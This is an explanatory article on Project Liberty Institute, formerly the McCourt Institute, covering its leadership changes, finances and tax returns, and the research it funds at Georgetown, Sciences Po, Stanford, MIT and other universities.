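# Project Liberty Institute (formerly the McCourt Institute) and its academic partnerships

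## What is Project Liberty Institute, and how did it grow out of the McCourt Institute?

Project Liberty Institute is an American nonprofit that pays for university research on technology and society, looks after an open standard for social networks, and argues for laws that would give people more control over their data. It is part of Project Liberty, the businessman Frank McCourt's wider initiative. McCourt started the institute in 2021 as the McCourt Institute, with two founding academic partners: Georgetown University in Washington and Sciences Po, a Paris university that specialises in the social sciences. The institute dropped his surname from its name in the first half of 2023.

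McCourt, a property developer from Boston, owned the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team from 2004 to 2012 and now owns the football club Olympique de Marseille. He is executive chairman of McCourt Global, a private family company with interests in property, sport, media and finance. He graduated from Georgetown in 1975 and has sat on its board of directors for many years, according to *Frank McCourt*, a biographical page on Project Liberty's website.

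### What Project Liberty wants

McCourt founded Project Liberty in 2019 and launched it publicly on 21 June 2021. He objected that a few social media companies control people's data, profit from it and divide societies in the process. "These problems can't be regulated away," he said when Project Liberty (2021) announced the launch. He proposed instead to build a different foundation for social networks and give it to the public.

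McCourt committed $100 million at the launch, $25 million of it to that technology and $75 million to the Institute. The project was about infrastructure, but a technical standard that fixes how an app records a friendship can't settle who decides what users may post or who gets a share of the money. McCourt wanted scholars to work on such questions beside the engineers. In a November 2021 statement to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, he described thinkers from many disciplines "working hand-in-hand with technologists" to build ethics into technology and plan its governance.

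The term "social graph" recurs throughout the Institute's work. It means the record of whom a user knows or follows and how they interact. On Instagram, it includes the accounts a person follows, the accounts that follow back, and the likes and comments between them. Instagram keeps that record, so anyone who quits the app leaves it behind.

Data portability is a user's ability to move data from one service to another, such as by downloading photographs from one site and uploading them to a rival. Interoperability goes further by letting separate services exchange data and messages continuously, as when a Gmail user emails an Outlook user. Portability helps people leave a platform, but they also need interoperability to stay in touch through it with friends who remain there.

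A data cooperative is a member-owned organisation that manages its members' data and bargains over its use on their behalf. Taxi drivers, for instance, could pool their trip records and sell access to a city's transport planners on terms the drivers had voted for, much as dairy farmers sell their milk through a cooperative.

The Decentralized Social Networking Protocol (DSNP) is Project Liberty's attempt to store the social graph, the record of who is connected to whom, outside any one platform. It is an open standard, a published set of rules that any developer may use, so two apps that follow it can read the same list of friends. The design draws on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single owner controls them. DSNP runs on infrastructure called Frequency, much as email protocols rely on servers to carry messages.

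In January 2026, Project Liberty (2026) reported that more than 16 million people had data on Frequency. It had reported over 13 million on its website in 2025. Both figures are the initiative's own counts, and neither measures how many people are active users.

The Institute also has a stake in this network. In November 2022 it accepted a donation of 50 million Frequency tokens, digital units that give their holders a say in the network and pay for its use. It recorded their value as zero because no market for them existed yet. In its tax return for 2024, available on Siviq, a website of nonprofit filings, the Institute also said it believes the tokens may gain value once people can trade them.

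### The launch in Washington and Paris

On the day of the launch, Sciences Po (2021) announced a partnership with the "McCourt Institute Foundation" and described the new body as an American research institute devoted to "Tech for the Common Good". Researchers from Sciences Po and Georgetown were to meet in Paris the next day for a working seminar. The Institute promised leadership appointments and its first grants for the autumn, but the grants did not come until the following March.

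The Institute's first executive director, Shéhérazade Semsar-de Boisséson, arrived on 10 November 2021. She had been founding chief executive of POLITICO Europe, the Brussels news organisation, and had earlier built a conference business in France. She was a Georgetown graduate and had served on the university's board. Her task was to get the Institute going and give it a public presence, and her experience organising conferences suited her to that work.

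The institute opened publicly on 10 March 2022 with a half-day event at Sciences Po on the future of technology governance. The programme dealt mainly with Web3 (online services built on blockchains) and how to govern it. Sciences Po Alumni's *McCourt institute inaugural event* (2022) lists McCourt, the sociologist Dominique Cardon, and Marie-Laure Denis, who headed the French data protection authority, among the speakers. The organisers announced the 2022 grants at the opening session, according to Content Engine's *McCourt Institute launches in Paris with a public half-day event*. Each of the two universities was to receive $25 million over ten years.

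Another speaker in Paris was Maria Cancian, dean of Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, which is easily confused with the McCourt Institute. The School is part of the university and awards degrees. It grew out of a certificate programme that began in 1980, and it took McCourt's name in October 2013 after he gave $100 million, according to the School's *Our History*. He gave it another $100 million in March 2021, three months before he launched Project Liberty with a commitment of the same size. The McCourt Institute was a separate nonprofit, and the School called it "an independent organization" when Georgetown announced its first grants under the partnership.

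Press reports have confused the two. In November 2021 The Hoya reported Cancian as saying that a $100 million donation "to the McCourt Institute" had made the partnership with Sciences Po possible. In the email it then quoted, she was referring to McCourt's second $100 million for the School, part of which supported the School's own work with the Institute.

### A new name and new leaders

Semsar-de Boisséson stayed for about a year. In November 2022 McCourt chose her to run McCourt Global, which still called her old employer the McCourt Institute when she started in January 2023. On 14 June 2023 Project Liberty (2023) announced that Stanford University had joined as a third founding partner of "Project Liberty's institute (formerly The McCourt Institute)". The name therefore changed between January and June 2023. Project Liberty gave no reason for the change in the announcement. It had recently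 hired a chief executive whose duties included raising money from other donors, and dropping the founder's surname might have helped with that, but any link between the two is a guess.

That chief executive was Martina Larkin, who worked from London and had spent more than 15 years at the World Economic Forum. Her job, according to Project Liberty's *Frank McCourt Transitions to Executive Chairman of McCourt Global* (2022), was to bring together the initiative's work on technology, governance, policy and campaigning. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse became the Institute's executive director on 21 November 2022, working from its European headquarters on the Sciences Po campus. She had spent 16 years at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, and had helped set up a committee through which internet engineers advise the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Her first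 engagement was a UNESCO event in Paris, according to McCourt Global's *Project Liberty’s McCourt Institute Welcomes Constance Bommelaer de Leusse as Executive Director* (2022). Under her, the Institute was diplomatic and largely European in character, though Stanford's arrival also gave it what McCourt called an anchor in Silicon Valley.

It is not clear when Bommelaer de Leusse left. Larkin left in January 2024, and Tomicah Tillemann became the nonprofit's interim chief executive and the first president of Project Liberty as a whole. Tillemann had written speeches for Hillary Clinton at the State Department and later led policy work at Andreessen Horowitz and Haun Ventures, two venture capital firms that invest in blockchain companies. McCourt Global announced that Tillemann would advise both the nonprofit and Amplica Labs, the company's technology business, and that McCourt had now committed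 a total of $500 million to the two.

The nonprofit dismissed all its staff in Britain that same month and then closed its office there. Project Liberty still named Sciences Po as a partner then. A year later, its short list of example partners was Georgetown, Stanford and ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. Such a list is weak evidence about any one partnership, but the Institute had clearly become more American, with the British office closed and a president in Washington.

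The name "Institute" also came to cover more. In 2023 it referred to the governance arm of a nonprofit called Project Liberty. In January 2024 McCourt Global called the nonprofit the Project Liberty Foundation. By September 2024 Project Liberty listed Tillemann as interim chief executive of "Project Liberty Institute", apparently the same nonprofit under the name its research arm had used.

Sheila Warren became the institute's permanent chief executive on 13 January 2025. A lawyer, she had founded the World Economic Forum's blockchain team and then led the Crypto Council for Innovation, a trade association for the cryptocurrency industry. She became chief strategy and operations officer of Project Liberty at the same time. According to Project Liberty (2025), her duties included work on the People's Bid, McCourt's attempt to buy the video app TikTok and put its users in charge of their data.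 The head of a research charity was therefore also helping with a corporate acquisition, for which Project Liberty said it had secured $20 billion in commitments.

Warren left within about a year, though the date has to be inferred. She was still chief executive on 29 April 2025, according to BMA's *Sheila Warren* (2025), a CV from a board she sits on. The Institute also named her as the person who keeps its books in its 2024 tax return, which must have been completed after 25 May 2025 because it mentions an event that day. By January 2026 other people were running the Institute. CfC St. Moritz's *Sheila Warren*, an undated conference profile, lists the Institute as her most recent executive post and gives no reason for her departure.

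### The reorganisation of January 2026

On 22 January 2026, Project Liberty split into Project Liberty Labs, which develops technology; the Institute; and the Alliance, a network of more than 175 partner organisations. McCourt tied the change to "agentic AI", AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Joe Riley became chief executive of Labs, and Braxton Woodham, a co-creator of DSNP and Frequency, became its president. Riley also remained chief financial and operating officer of McCourt Global.

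Tillemann, who also speaks for the wider initiative, became president of the Institute, and Jeb Bell became its executive director. Bell appears to be the James Bell who was the Institute's head of strategic insights in 2024, which would make his appointment an internal promotion. He runs the daily operations, staff and academic partnerships, and continues his international policy work on DSNP. Project Liberty has published no later appointments, and its website still listed Tillemann as president in April 2026, so he and Bell presumably still lead the Institute in late 2026.

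### Legal form and board

The Institute is a Delaware corporation with its office in New York. It dates from 2021 and has been tax-exempt since May 2022, according to Holdings' *Project Liberty Institute*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits. Its status is that of a 501(c)(3), the American legal category for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from tax, and the charity may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only within limits. (The Project Liberty Action Network, which dates from 2023, is a separate body under 501(c)(4), a category with more freedom to lobby.)

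The Institute reported 12 employees and three voting board members in its 2024 tax return. The board members were evidently McCourt as chair, Alberto Beeck as a director and Cancian as secretary. According to Siviq's copy of the return, McCourt worked an average of two hours a week, Beeck 15 minutes and Cancian three minutes. The Institute counted all three as independent, a tax term that chiefly concerns whether directors take pay from a charity or do business with it. It does not measure how close they are to the founder, McCourt.

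The officers who ran the Institute that year had even closer ties to McCourt. Tillemann, treasurer Riley and head of operations Kila Englebrook all had business relationships with him. Tillemann worked an average of 15 hours a week for the Institute and drew no salary from it; McCourt Global paid him.

Project Liberty also publishes the names of prominent advisers, whom it called a "Board of Stewards" in 2024. They included John DeGioia, then president of Georgetown, and Dava Newman, then director of the MIT Media Lab. McCourt was the only adviser with a vote on the Institute's legal board.

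### From the common good to "pro-human" AI

In 2021 McCourt described the Institute's purpose as applied research on "technology for the common good". By late 2022 its emphasis was digital governance, the rules and institutions that determine who has authority online and who is accountable for it. AI received little attention, and the launch announcement mentioned it only once, in a remark by the chair of Sciences Po's trustees.

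Project Liberty now places the Institute at the centre of a global effort to build "an open, pro-human AI ecosystem". In context, "pro-human" means AI that leaves people in control of their data and shares the benefits with them, though Project Liberty does not strictly define the term. Much of the older programme continues under the new label. In 2024 Project Liberty wanted people to have choice, voice and a stake in the internet, and the Institute now wants the same for them in AI. DSNP, once intended as a remedy for social media, is now meant to help people interact with AI models without giving up their data.

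The Institute's approach to policy and research has also changed in substance. McCourt initially doubted that regulation could solve the problem, but the Institute now drafts and promotes policy, and it counts the Digital Choice Act, a data-rights law that Utah passed first, among its results. The founding partners were meant to study how technology affects society. The Institute still promises that its partner universities work independently, but according to Project Liberty, it now also aims to prove, through research and models, that pro-human AI can be first-rate technology and compete in the market, a conclusion it has reached in advance.

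## Which universities has it funded, how much, and who chooses the projects?

The Institute promised $25 million over ten years to each of its two founding partners, Georgetown and Sciences Po. It has since also worked with Stanford, MIT, Harvard and ETH Zurich, but much less is public about those agreements. It granted MIT $7.3 million for a single project and gave ETH Zurich's American foundation $200,000. No sum appears to be public for Stanford or Harvard.

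McCourt committed $75 million to the Institute at its launch, enough to cover both ten-year pledges with $25 million left over. However, Georgetown's money seems to have come from McCourt separately.

### Georgetown

In a letter of 25 March 2021, Georgetown's president announced McCourt's second $100 million gift to the McCourt School. Half was for financial aid and scholarships and half for faculty and research, according to Georgetown University's *Announcing a $100 million gift to Georgetown’s McCourt School* (2021). The president did not mention a McCourt Institute in the letter. But in June, the McCourt School said that Georgetown had received $25 million from McCourt in March for research and other work with the new Institute. The Hoya later reported that the $25 million was part of the $100 million.

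The following year the Institute counted the same money as its own. It "has pledged to provide $50 million over 10 years" to Georgetown and Sciences Po, according to Project Liberty's *McCourt Institute Announces Recipients of 2022 Research Grants to Advance Ethical Technology* (2022). Georgetown's $25 million is therefore included in both McCourt's $100 million for the School and the Institute's $50 million for research, so adding the two published totals counts it twice. McCourt's direct gift probably explains why the Institute reported no grants to Georgetown in its tax returns for 2022 through 2024.

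### Sciences Po

The Institute was to give Sciences Po $25 million under an agreement between the foundation that manages Sciences Po, the university's American foundation, and the "McCourt Institute Foundation". The university's donations committee approved the grant before Sciences Po (2021) announced it. The money was for projects lasting one or more years, particularly on public policy, ethics and law.

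The partnership lasted for at least three calls for proposals, the third with a deadline of 1 December 2023. In April 2024 Project Liberty still called Sciences Po a founding partner on its website. McCourt Global's *Project Liberty Institute Inaugural Summit Hosted in Boston* also lists the university among the academic partners. The report is undated but must be from 2024 or later because it mentions McCourt's $500 million commitment.

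By September 2024, Project Liberty no longer named Sciences Po among the Institute's partners. When it publicised a collection of essays from Stanford that month, it listed the partners as Georgetown, Stanford, ETH Zurich and "other leading academic institutions". In April 2026 the Institute named Georgetown, Stanford, ETH Zurich, MIT, Harvard "and others". It would be odd to leave out a founding partner with a $25 million grant while naming newer ones, though the unnamed institutions in either list could include Sciences Po.

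Neither side appears to have announced an end to the agreement or explained the omission. The original ten-year term would run until 2031. It is unclear how much of the $25 million Sciences Po has received.

### Stanford

Stanford joined in June 2023. The university said it would receive "philanthropic support" but gave no figure in Stanford Report's *Stanford Joins International Initiative to Strengthen Democracy and Foster Responsible Technology* (2023). The support was for work at three existing centres, which Stanford University calls the hubs of the partnership:

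- The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society planned to expand a programme that puts ethics teaching into the core computer science courses. It also planned fellowships for students and people working in industry, and a free library of case studies.
- The Cyber Policy Center was to open a programme on governing generative AI, virtual reality and blockchains under Nathaniel Persily, a law professor. Florence G'sell, who held a chair at Sciences Po, was to help lead it for the first year.
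- The Digital Economy Lab, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, was to study social media and AI and publish a series of essays modelled on the Federalist Papers, the 18th-century case for the US Constitution.

Stanford was to use the money for teaching and staff as well as research. Researchers at Sciences Po competed for grants for particular projects.

The Institute reported no grant to Stanford in its tax returns for 2023 or 2024, so the money presumably comes from McCourt or another of his organisations. McCourt is the most likely source because he
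 personally gave money to Georgetown, but Stanford credited only "Project Liberty", a name that covers several organisations.

### MIT, Harvard and ETH Zurich

MIT's funding is easier to trace because the Institute granted it directly. In 2022 the Institute awarded $7,325,581 each to MIT's Center for Constructive Communication and Cortico, a Boston organisation. Both grants were for RealTalk, a social network designed for dialogue. Together they made up 96% of the money the Institute granted to American organisations that year.

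The Institute granted MIT another $120,000 in 2024. Grantable, a website for people seeking grants, also lists $120,000 for MIT under 2025, for research by a group that works on network architecture. That could be a separate award or the same one listed under a different year.

Harvard's involvement began in October 2023 with the Applied Social Media Lab at the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The center's *BKC and Project Liberty Announce New BKC Lab* (2023) said the lab would grow out of its existing Institute for Rebooting Social Media and connect academic research with practice. Project Liberty Institute reported no grants to Harvard from 2022 to 2024.

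The center also called MIT a "founding partner" of Project Liberty, alongside Georgetown, Sciences Po and Stanford, though Project Liberty had named only the other three that June. The title evidently has no fixed meaning, and it doesn't reliably show how much money a university gets or on what terms.

The only publicly known funding amount for ETH Zurich is $200,000, which Grantable's *McCourt Institute Research Grants* lists under 2025. The Institute gave the money to the university's American foundation for research on how to evaluate the ethical development and use of AI.

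### What the tax returns record

Readers can check all these announcements against the Institute's tax returns. Intellispect, a website that reproduces nonprofit filings, has the 2022 return in detail, and Grantable lists the main totals for the following two years.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | New grants to US organisations | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.8 million | $39.1 million | $15.3 million | $1.3 million |
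| 2023 | $15.0 million | $9.4 million | $0.8 million | $6.2 million |
| 2024 | $26.6 million | $6.1 million | $0.2 million | $7.5 million |

The first row shows that the Institute spent almost three times what it took in, and at the end of the year it owed $45.9 million in unpaid grants against $1.3 million in assets. Much of this imbalance comes from the way American charities account for promised grants.

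A charity that makes an unconditional promise must record the whole amount as an expense that year, even if it will pay in instalments. Suppose it promises a university $10 million in ten equal instalments and pays the first one immediately. It records an expense of about $10 million and a debt of $9 million. Each later payment reduces the debt by $1 million but isn't recorded as a new expense. Accountants usually discount the later instalments, because a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so the recorded figures are somewhat lower. If the promise depends on a condition, such as reaching a milestone, the charity records the expense only when the university meets it.

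Grants made up $36.6 million of the Institute's expenses in 2022. Four American organisations were due $15.3 million: MIT, Cortico, Common Sense Media ($425,000) and Heterodox Academy ($250,000). The other $21.3 million was for recipients abroad, whom the Institute did not name.

Sciences Po is the most likely recipient of the foreign money. It was the only foreign university with an announced pledge, and that pledge of $25 million over ten years could well be worth about $21 million after discounting. But the match may be a coincidence. The Institute's accounts imply that it started 2022 with debts about $19.6 million greater than its assets, so it had apparently recorded other large promises in 2021, the year Sciences Po announced the partnership.

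The Institute made only $215,000 in new grants in 2024, but it most likely also paid about $19 million towards promises from earlier years. Its revenue exceeded its expenses by $20.5 million that year, yet its assets grew by only $1.2 million. By the same calculation, it still owed about $26 million at the end of 2024. These are rough estimates, and a cancelled pledge would also have reduced the debt, so the totals don't show whether the Institute paid Sciences Po or the two sides ended their agreement early.

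The universities also depended on donors continuing to give. At the end of 2022 the Institute recorded no pledges owed to it, which suggests that it did not treat the unpaid part of McCourt's $75 million as a binding promise. It continued to receive money, taking in $55.4 million from 2022 through 2024, but it had little in the bank to back a promise of ten years' funding to a partner.

Grantable lists 12 grants totaling $1.91 million for 2025. More than half of that was a single $1 million grant for online safety tools, and the ETH Zurich grant was the second largest of the examples given.

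Websites that copy these filings disagree about dates. Kindora, another site for grant seekers, puts the large MIT and Cortico grants in 2023, though the Institute reported them for 2022. It also lists grants totalling $770,000 under 2024, and that amount matches the Institute's total for 2023. Kindora probably dates grants to the year after the one each return covers. Anyone who combined its list with Intellispect's could count $14.7 million twice.

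### Who chooses the projects

The Institute has had a say in choosing projects at Sciences Po and Georgetown from the start. The 2021 plan called for a steering committee based at Sciences Po that would meet twice a year and include scientific experts and members from the university's leadership, its American foundation, Georgetown and the McCourt Institute Foundation. For the first awards, in March 2022, a committee representing the faculty of both universities and the McCourt Institute chose 17 projects by 28 researchers. The universities then administered the money.

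Project Liberty later played down its own role in the process. It said on its website that university steering committees "selected and administered" the projects directly, and that the projects kept "full academic freedom". But the committees were also supposed to ensure that projects "contribute toward the overall vision of Project Liberty". Project Liberty listed 15 committee members across Georgetown, Sciences Po and Stanford. Fourteen held university posts, and the other was the president of Amplica Labs, McCourt Global's technology business.

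Representatives of Sciences Po and Project Liberty Institute were to assess applications to the Institute's *Call for Expressions of Interest for Research Projects*, which closed in December 2023. Each team needed at least one permanent member of the Sciences Po faculty, and a project could last up to three years. The committee could approve a project on condition that the team revised its budget.

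The call covered nine areas of technology, from digital identity to brain-computer interfaces. One was infrastructure protocols, with the Institute's own standard, DSNP, as the example. Applicants had to explain how their findings could lead to changes in governance. The Institute asked for annual reports and regular meetings, but taking part in its events and helping with its policy briefs were optional.

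Georgetown's current programme is narrower. In February 2026 the McCourt School's Tech & Public Policy (TPP) center invited proposals on social media and chatbots, digital governance and AI agents, and the regulation of technology. It judges proposals on fit with its mission, academic merit and likely effect on policy. According to the school's *Grants Program*, the selection committee includes Georgetown faculty and representatives of partner universities and the Institute.

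Most of these grants are worth $100,000 to $150,000 and last one year, after which researchers can apply again. Only Georgetown faculty and research staff can lead a project, though they may bring in outsiders. TPP says it is "particularly eager" to support interdisciplinary projects in partnership with the Institute, but its suggested topics do not include DSNP.

Stanford gave its own professors more control. A faculty committee was to "lead and oversee" the university's activities. Its five members when the partnership began were Brynjolfsson, Persily, the political scientists Rob Reich and Michael McFaul, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Stanford did not announce a seat for the Institute, but it too put the donor's technology on the agenda, including DSNP among the topics for Brynjolfsson's lab.

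Less is known about how the Institute chose its direct grants to MIT, Cortico and ETH Zurich. It has not described a university committee for them, and its own staff and board presumably made the decisions.

### How independent is the research?

The universities protect researchers best once a project has started. Sciences Po said its agreement guaranteed the "total independence" of research from the donor's own projects, particularly in choosing research protocols and publishing results. A researcher who found that DSNP made online abuse harder to control should therefore be free to publish that.

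A guarantee of this kind has little effect on which questions get funded. The Institute helps choose the projects at Georgetown, as it did at Sciences Po, and it favours work that leads to practical solutions. A sceptical historian of digital reform movements may find it harder to win a grant than someone designing a new model of data ownership, even if nobody interferes with either's work. Many funders have priorities, though, and Sciences Po's call was broad enough to include research unconnected to Project Liberty's products.

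The Institute's interest in DSNP puts it in a more awkward position than an ordinary foundation, because its Frequency tokens could gain value if the network succeeds. According to Leaders Magazine's *Enhancing Digital Governance*, Bommelaer de Leusse argued when she ran the Institute that people may see industry as biased when it leads debates about technology, whereas "we are impartial". That claim is hard to accept because an executive from McCourt's technology business sat on the committee overseeing the grants.

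The grant that most clearly served the donor's technology was Cortico's $7.3 million, which was outside the university programmes. Its stated purposes included moving RealTalk onto DSNP. A charity may reasonably pay for software it believes in, but this was product development, and promises about academic freedom have little bearing on it.

Short grants could also give the Institute some influence at Georgetown. Researchers who want a second year of money must go back to a committee that includes the Institute's representatives, and might try not to annoy those representatives. Sciences Po's three-year projects gave researchers more security. There is no public evidence that the Institute has blocked a renewal or punished an unwelcome finding.

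Some people have also had roles on both sides of these partnerships. Cancian, the Institute's board secretary in 2024, was dean of the McCourt School when Georgetown announced its first grants, and Project Liberty's list of committee members includes the school's dean. Joseph White was board secretary in 2022, so Cancian took the post later, and it is unclear whether she was still dean then. If she was, she had duties both to the funder and to a school whose researchers it supported.

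McCourt has also had a seat on Georgetown's board, the university's then president was a Project Liberty adviser, and Bommelaer de Leusse taught part-time at Sciences Po while she ran the Institute. Such ties are common between universities and large donors and don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they make it more important that someone without a stake in the partnership has a say over the money. Sciences Po planned to include scientific experts on its committee, and its donations committee reviewed the original gift. Georgetown's use of representatives from partner universities is a weaker check, because those universities may depend on the same donor.

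Public criticism of the agreements seems scarce, both in France and at Georgetown. When The Hoya covered the partnership in November 2021, it quoted McCourt, Cancian and the Institute's new executive director, but no critics. That may mean few people objected or few looked closely. The full agreements and the committees' voting records do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often the Institute's representatives got their way or which proposals they turned down.

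## What have the grants and fellowships produced?

Georgetown has published the names of the projects it chose, so readers can see which questions the Institute helped to pay for. The findings are harder to trace because grant announcements describe plans, and an academic paper may appear years later with the funder named only in the acknowledgements. The McCourt Institute (2022) promised to help make findings public as projects ended, and Project Liberty later made the same promise about all the research it supports. The most visible results so far are dialogue software from MIT and Cortico and a collection of essays from Stanford, both outside the annual grant rounds.

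### The grant rounds

Nine of the 17 projects in the first round, in March 2022, were at Georgetown and received $2.3 million, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Georgetown awards $2.3M in first round of research grants*. That leaves eight for Sciences Po. Guillaume Plantin, its dean of research at the time, singled out two subjects: evidence-based fact-checking of online political debates, and the legal framework that should cover AI in business and politics.

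One of the Georgetown grants linked the two universities. Sciences Po's médialab, which studies digital society, and the McCourt School's Massive Data Institute planned to write a shared research agenda on how social media reflects and influences political life, and to look for joint projects. The grant was mostly for planning, so any findings would have to come from later work.

Georgetown awarded nearly $2 million for 2023–24 and about $1.5 million in each of the next two rounds. The 2024–25 money went to seven projects. The smallest grant was $30,000 for an archive on the founding of the US Digital Service, a government technology team, and the largest was $440,000 for a study of the 2024 presidential election, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Tech & Public Policy program supports research in election misinformation*.

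Georgetown's TPP spread the next $1.5 million over 15 projects by 24 Georgetown researchers, so the average grant fell from about $215,000 to $100,000. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Tech & Public Policy program awards $1.5M in grants* has the heading "2026-2027", but the awards almost certainly belong to 2025–26. They probably date from between October 2024 and June 2025. One project involves Renée DiResta, an expert on online manipulation whose appointment the school announced in October 2024, according to its *Archive*. Another was to study a New York law due to take effect in June 2025.

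Money from the 2026 call was due to reach researchers from 1 July. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt School’s Tech & Public Policy Center Awards New Funding* lists nine projects on themes that closely match those of the call:

- Andrea Headley is surveying 350 cities and 150 counties to map the use of AI in American criminal justice. Her team will also ask justice staff and affected communities whether they consider the tools fair.
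- Amy Killelea is studying how health insurers use AI to decide whether to approve treatment in advance.
- Jishnu Das is testing whether AI-assisted winter schools help primary school children in Quetta, Pakistan, learn basic skills.
- Tiago Ventura is building a secure way for volunteers to give researchers parts of their conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT.
- Nejla Asimovic is investigating whether people react with less outrage online after reflecting on how algorithms amplify it.
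- Renée DiResta is testing whether language models can help people write better Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to social media posts, about health misinformation.
- Jonathan Ladd is running a national survey on the public's hopes and fears about AI and the technology industry.
- Meg Leta Jones and Paul Ohm are working with state attorneys general to document possible breaches of privacy and AI rules.
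- Erik Voeten is examining how American AI regulation affects the adoption of American AI abroad.

The school gave no total for these awards. At the usual $100,000 to $150,000 each, nine grants would total $900,000 to $1.35 million.

None of the nine projects is about DSNP or data cooperatives. Earlier rounds supported work on space security, AI-enabled weapons and virtual-reality training for police officers. This range is some evidence that the Institute hasn't steered Georgetown's research towards its own technology, though the proposals the committee rejected might give a different impression.

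### The Data Co-ops Project

One of the first Georgetown grants was much closer to the Institute's own cause. It went to a team of lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists studying how platforms use people's information to manipulate their behaviour and their access to information. Kobbi Nissim, the Georgetown computer scientist who led the team, had helped to invent differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. The team wanted a blueprint for technology that would make platforms more transparent and easier to regulate without exposing users' data.

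The Data Co-Op Lab's proposed remedy was a new layer of data co-ops between users and platforms, according to its *About Us* page. The co-ops would protect people's privacy while helping society make better use of their data.

Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, gave an example of how this might work. The two Yale researchers built on an idea from Nissim and Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, to create PURESearch, a program that reorders search results for a co-op's members. For a member who dislikes cookie banners, the program fetches results from an ordinary search engine, checks which pages carry the label "has cookie banner", and moves those pages down the list. It handles the labels on the member's computer, so less personal data leaves the machine.

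Some labels will be wrong or dishonest, so the program gives each source a reputation. It compares the source's labels with the member's own and with those from sources that the member ranks higher. If the source disagrees with them a fraction *p* of the time, its reputation is 1 − 2*p*, with a minimum of zero. A source that disagrees 10% of the time scores 0.8, and one that disagrees half the time scores zero because it is no more useful than a coin toss.

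The program then takes a weighted average. Suppose a source with a reputation of 0.8 reports a cookie banner on a page, while an equally ranked source with a reputation of 0.4 denies it. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the average is (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.33. Because the member doesn't want banners, the program divides the page's relevance score by 1.33, and a score of 8 falls to 6. Complete certainty would halve the score, or double it if the member wanted the label.

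A single member's settings make no difference to a publisher, but if a large co-op steered its members away from pages with unnecessary banners, publishers would lose visitors and have a reason to remove the banners. Malchik and Feigenbaum compare this pressure to the bargaining power of a trade union. The pressure depends on enough people joining, which is also the main difficulty for any new union.

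Their paper came out in January 2022, two months before the Institute's first grants, so it isn't a result of that money. The Data Co-Op Lab's own list of publications, *Research*, has no entry dated later than 2021, but the list may be out of date, so it is poor evidence of what the team did with the grant. The Institute returned to the subject in its own report, *Data Co-ops as a Scalable Alternative to the Centralized Digital Economy* (2025).

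### Researchers who won repeat grants

Micah Sherr, another Georgetown computer scientist, has won grants in at least three rounds. His first, in 2022, funded research into how governments and others stop people from reading and publishing information online, and how to build tools to counter this censorship. His $116,346 grant for 2024–25 funded a study of an ethical problem with the existing tools.

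Many of these tools disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. For example, someone might reach a banned news site through Amazon's cloud servers, and the censor would see only a connection to Amazon. To stop this, the government would have to block Amazon's cloud entirely, which would cut off every local business that relies on it. The designers assume no government would accept that much collateral damage.

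If they are wrong, the harm falls on bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Sherr planned to work out how existing tools rely on this assumption and who would suffer if it failed. He would then develop ways to obtain people's informed consent and alternative designs that don't use bystanders as a shield. The McCourt School of Public Policy said the project would be the first to examine the ethics of the tactic. His next grant was for a prototype of a decentralised smartphone notification system intended to protect metadata, such as who contacted whom and when.

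The $440,000 election study was the largest grant of its round. Lisa Singh, Tiago Ventura and Leticia Bode set out to assess whether social media posts about the 2024 presidential election were true or misleading, and how human they seemed. They chose the second measure because ordinary users can't check who or what wrote a post and have to rely on their impression. That impression isn't a reliable test for AI, since language models can write naturally and people sometimes write mechanically. TPP extended the grant in the following round.

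Some researchers have moved from broad questions to more practical ones. Paul Ohm, Julie Cohen and Meg Leta Jones won a grant in 2022 to rethink the institutions that regulate technology companies, and the project received at least two more grants, including $182,700 for 2024–25. Ohm and Jones's 2026 project with attorneys general applies this work to enforcement. Headley first studied how the public views AI in criminal justice and is now documenting where police forces, courts and other agencies use it.

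Repeat grants show that the committee thought the work was worth continuing. They are weaker evidence of success than published findings, because a committee can renew a promising project before it has any results.

### RealTalk

The Institute's two largest known project grants, $7.3 million each to MIT's Center for Constructive Communication and its close partner Cortico, were both for RealTalk, which the Institute described as a social network for "authentic dialogue" and "deep listening". Project Liberty (2023) announced the collaboration that May and said the two organisations had more than $22 million in commitments from several donors, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Knight Foundation. If that total includes both of the Institute's grants, they made up about two-thirds of it.

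The MIT Center for Constructive Communication does exploratory research and builds prototypes, while Cortico develops and runs the conversation platform. Deb Roy directs the MIT center and co-founded Cortico. By 2024 he was also an adviser to DSNP, the donor's technology.

Cortico's platform is for small groups who agree to record a conversation. Organisers use AI to help find themes in the recordings, then select short audio clips so that others can hear the participants speak. They can also combine clips from different conversations into what The Tech's *realtalk@MIT* (2024) called "audio medleys". Madison, Wisconsin, used the platform to include residents' views when choosing a new police chief. More than 10,000 people had taken part in Cortico's conversations by May 2023, so the organisation already had a working product when its collaboration with Project Liberty began.

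Building a new social network was a more ambitious goal. Cortico built an online dialogue app, and MIT researchers tested it with high-school students, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Real Talk Summer Internship Program*. The center has since archived the internship programme. Roy acknowledged from the start that no platform they developed could compete with existing social media as entertainment, according to the MIT Media Lab's *MIT’s Center for Constructive Communication takes aim at the destructive nature*.

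At MIT, the name is now better known from realtalk@MIT, a campus programme that started in August 2024. Its first day of conversations drew 92 participants. Of these, 88% said they were satisfied and 67% were interested in doing it again, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *2024-2025 Report*. But the participants had chosen to come. Attendance from the groups of new students was low, the organisers had technical problems with Cortico's app, and few people kept using it.

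Some students didn't like being recorded, and others found the programme too serious. The organisers made recording optional, and stopped using Cortico's mobile app and relied mainly on its desktop software. They also introduced dinners, card games and other informal events. By the end of the first year they had held 92 conversations with more than 400 people.

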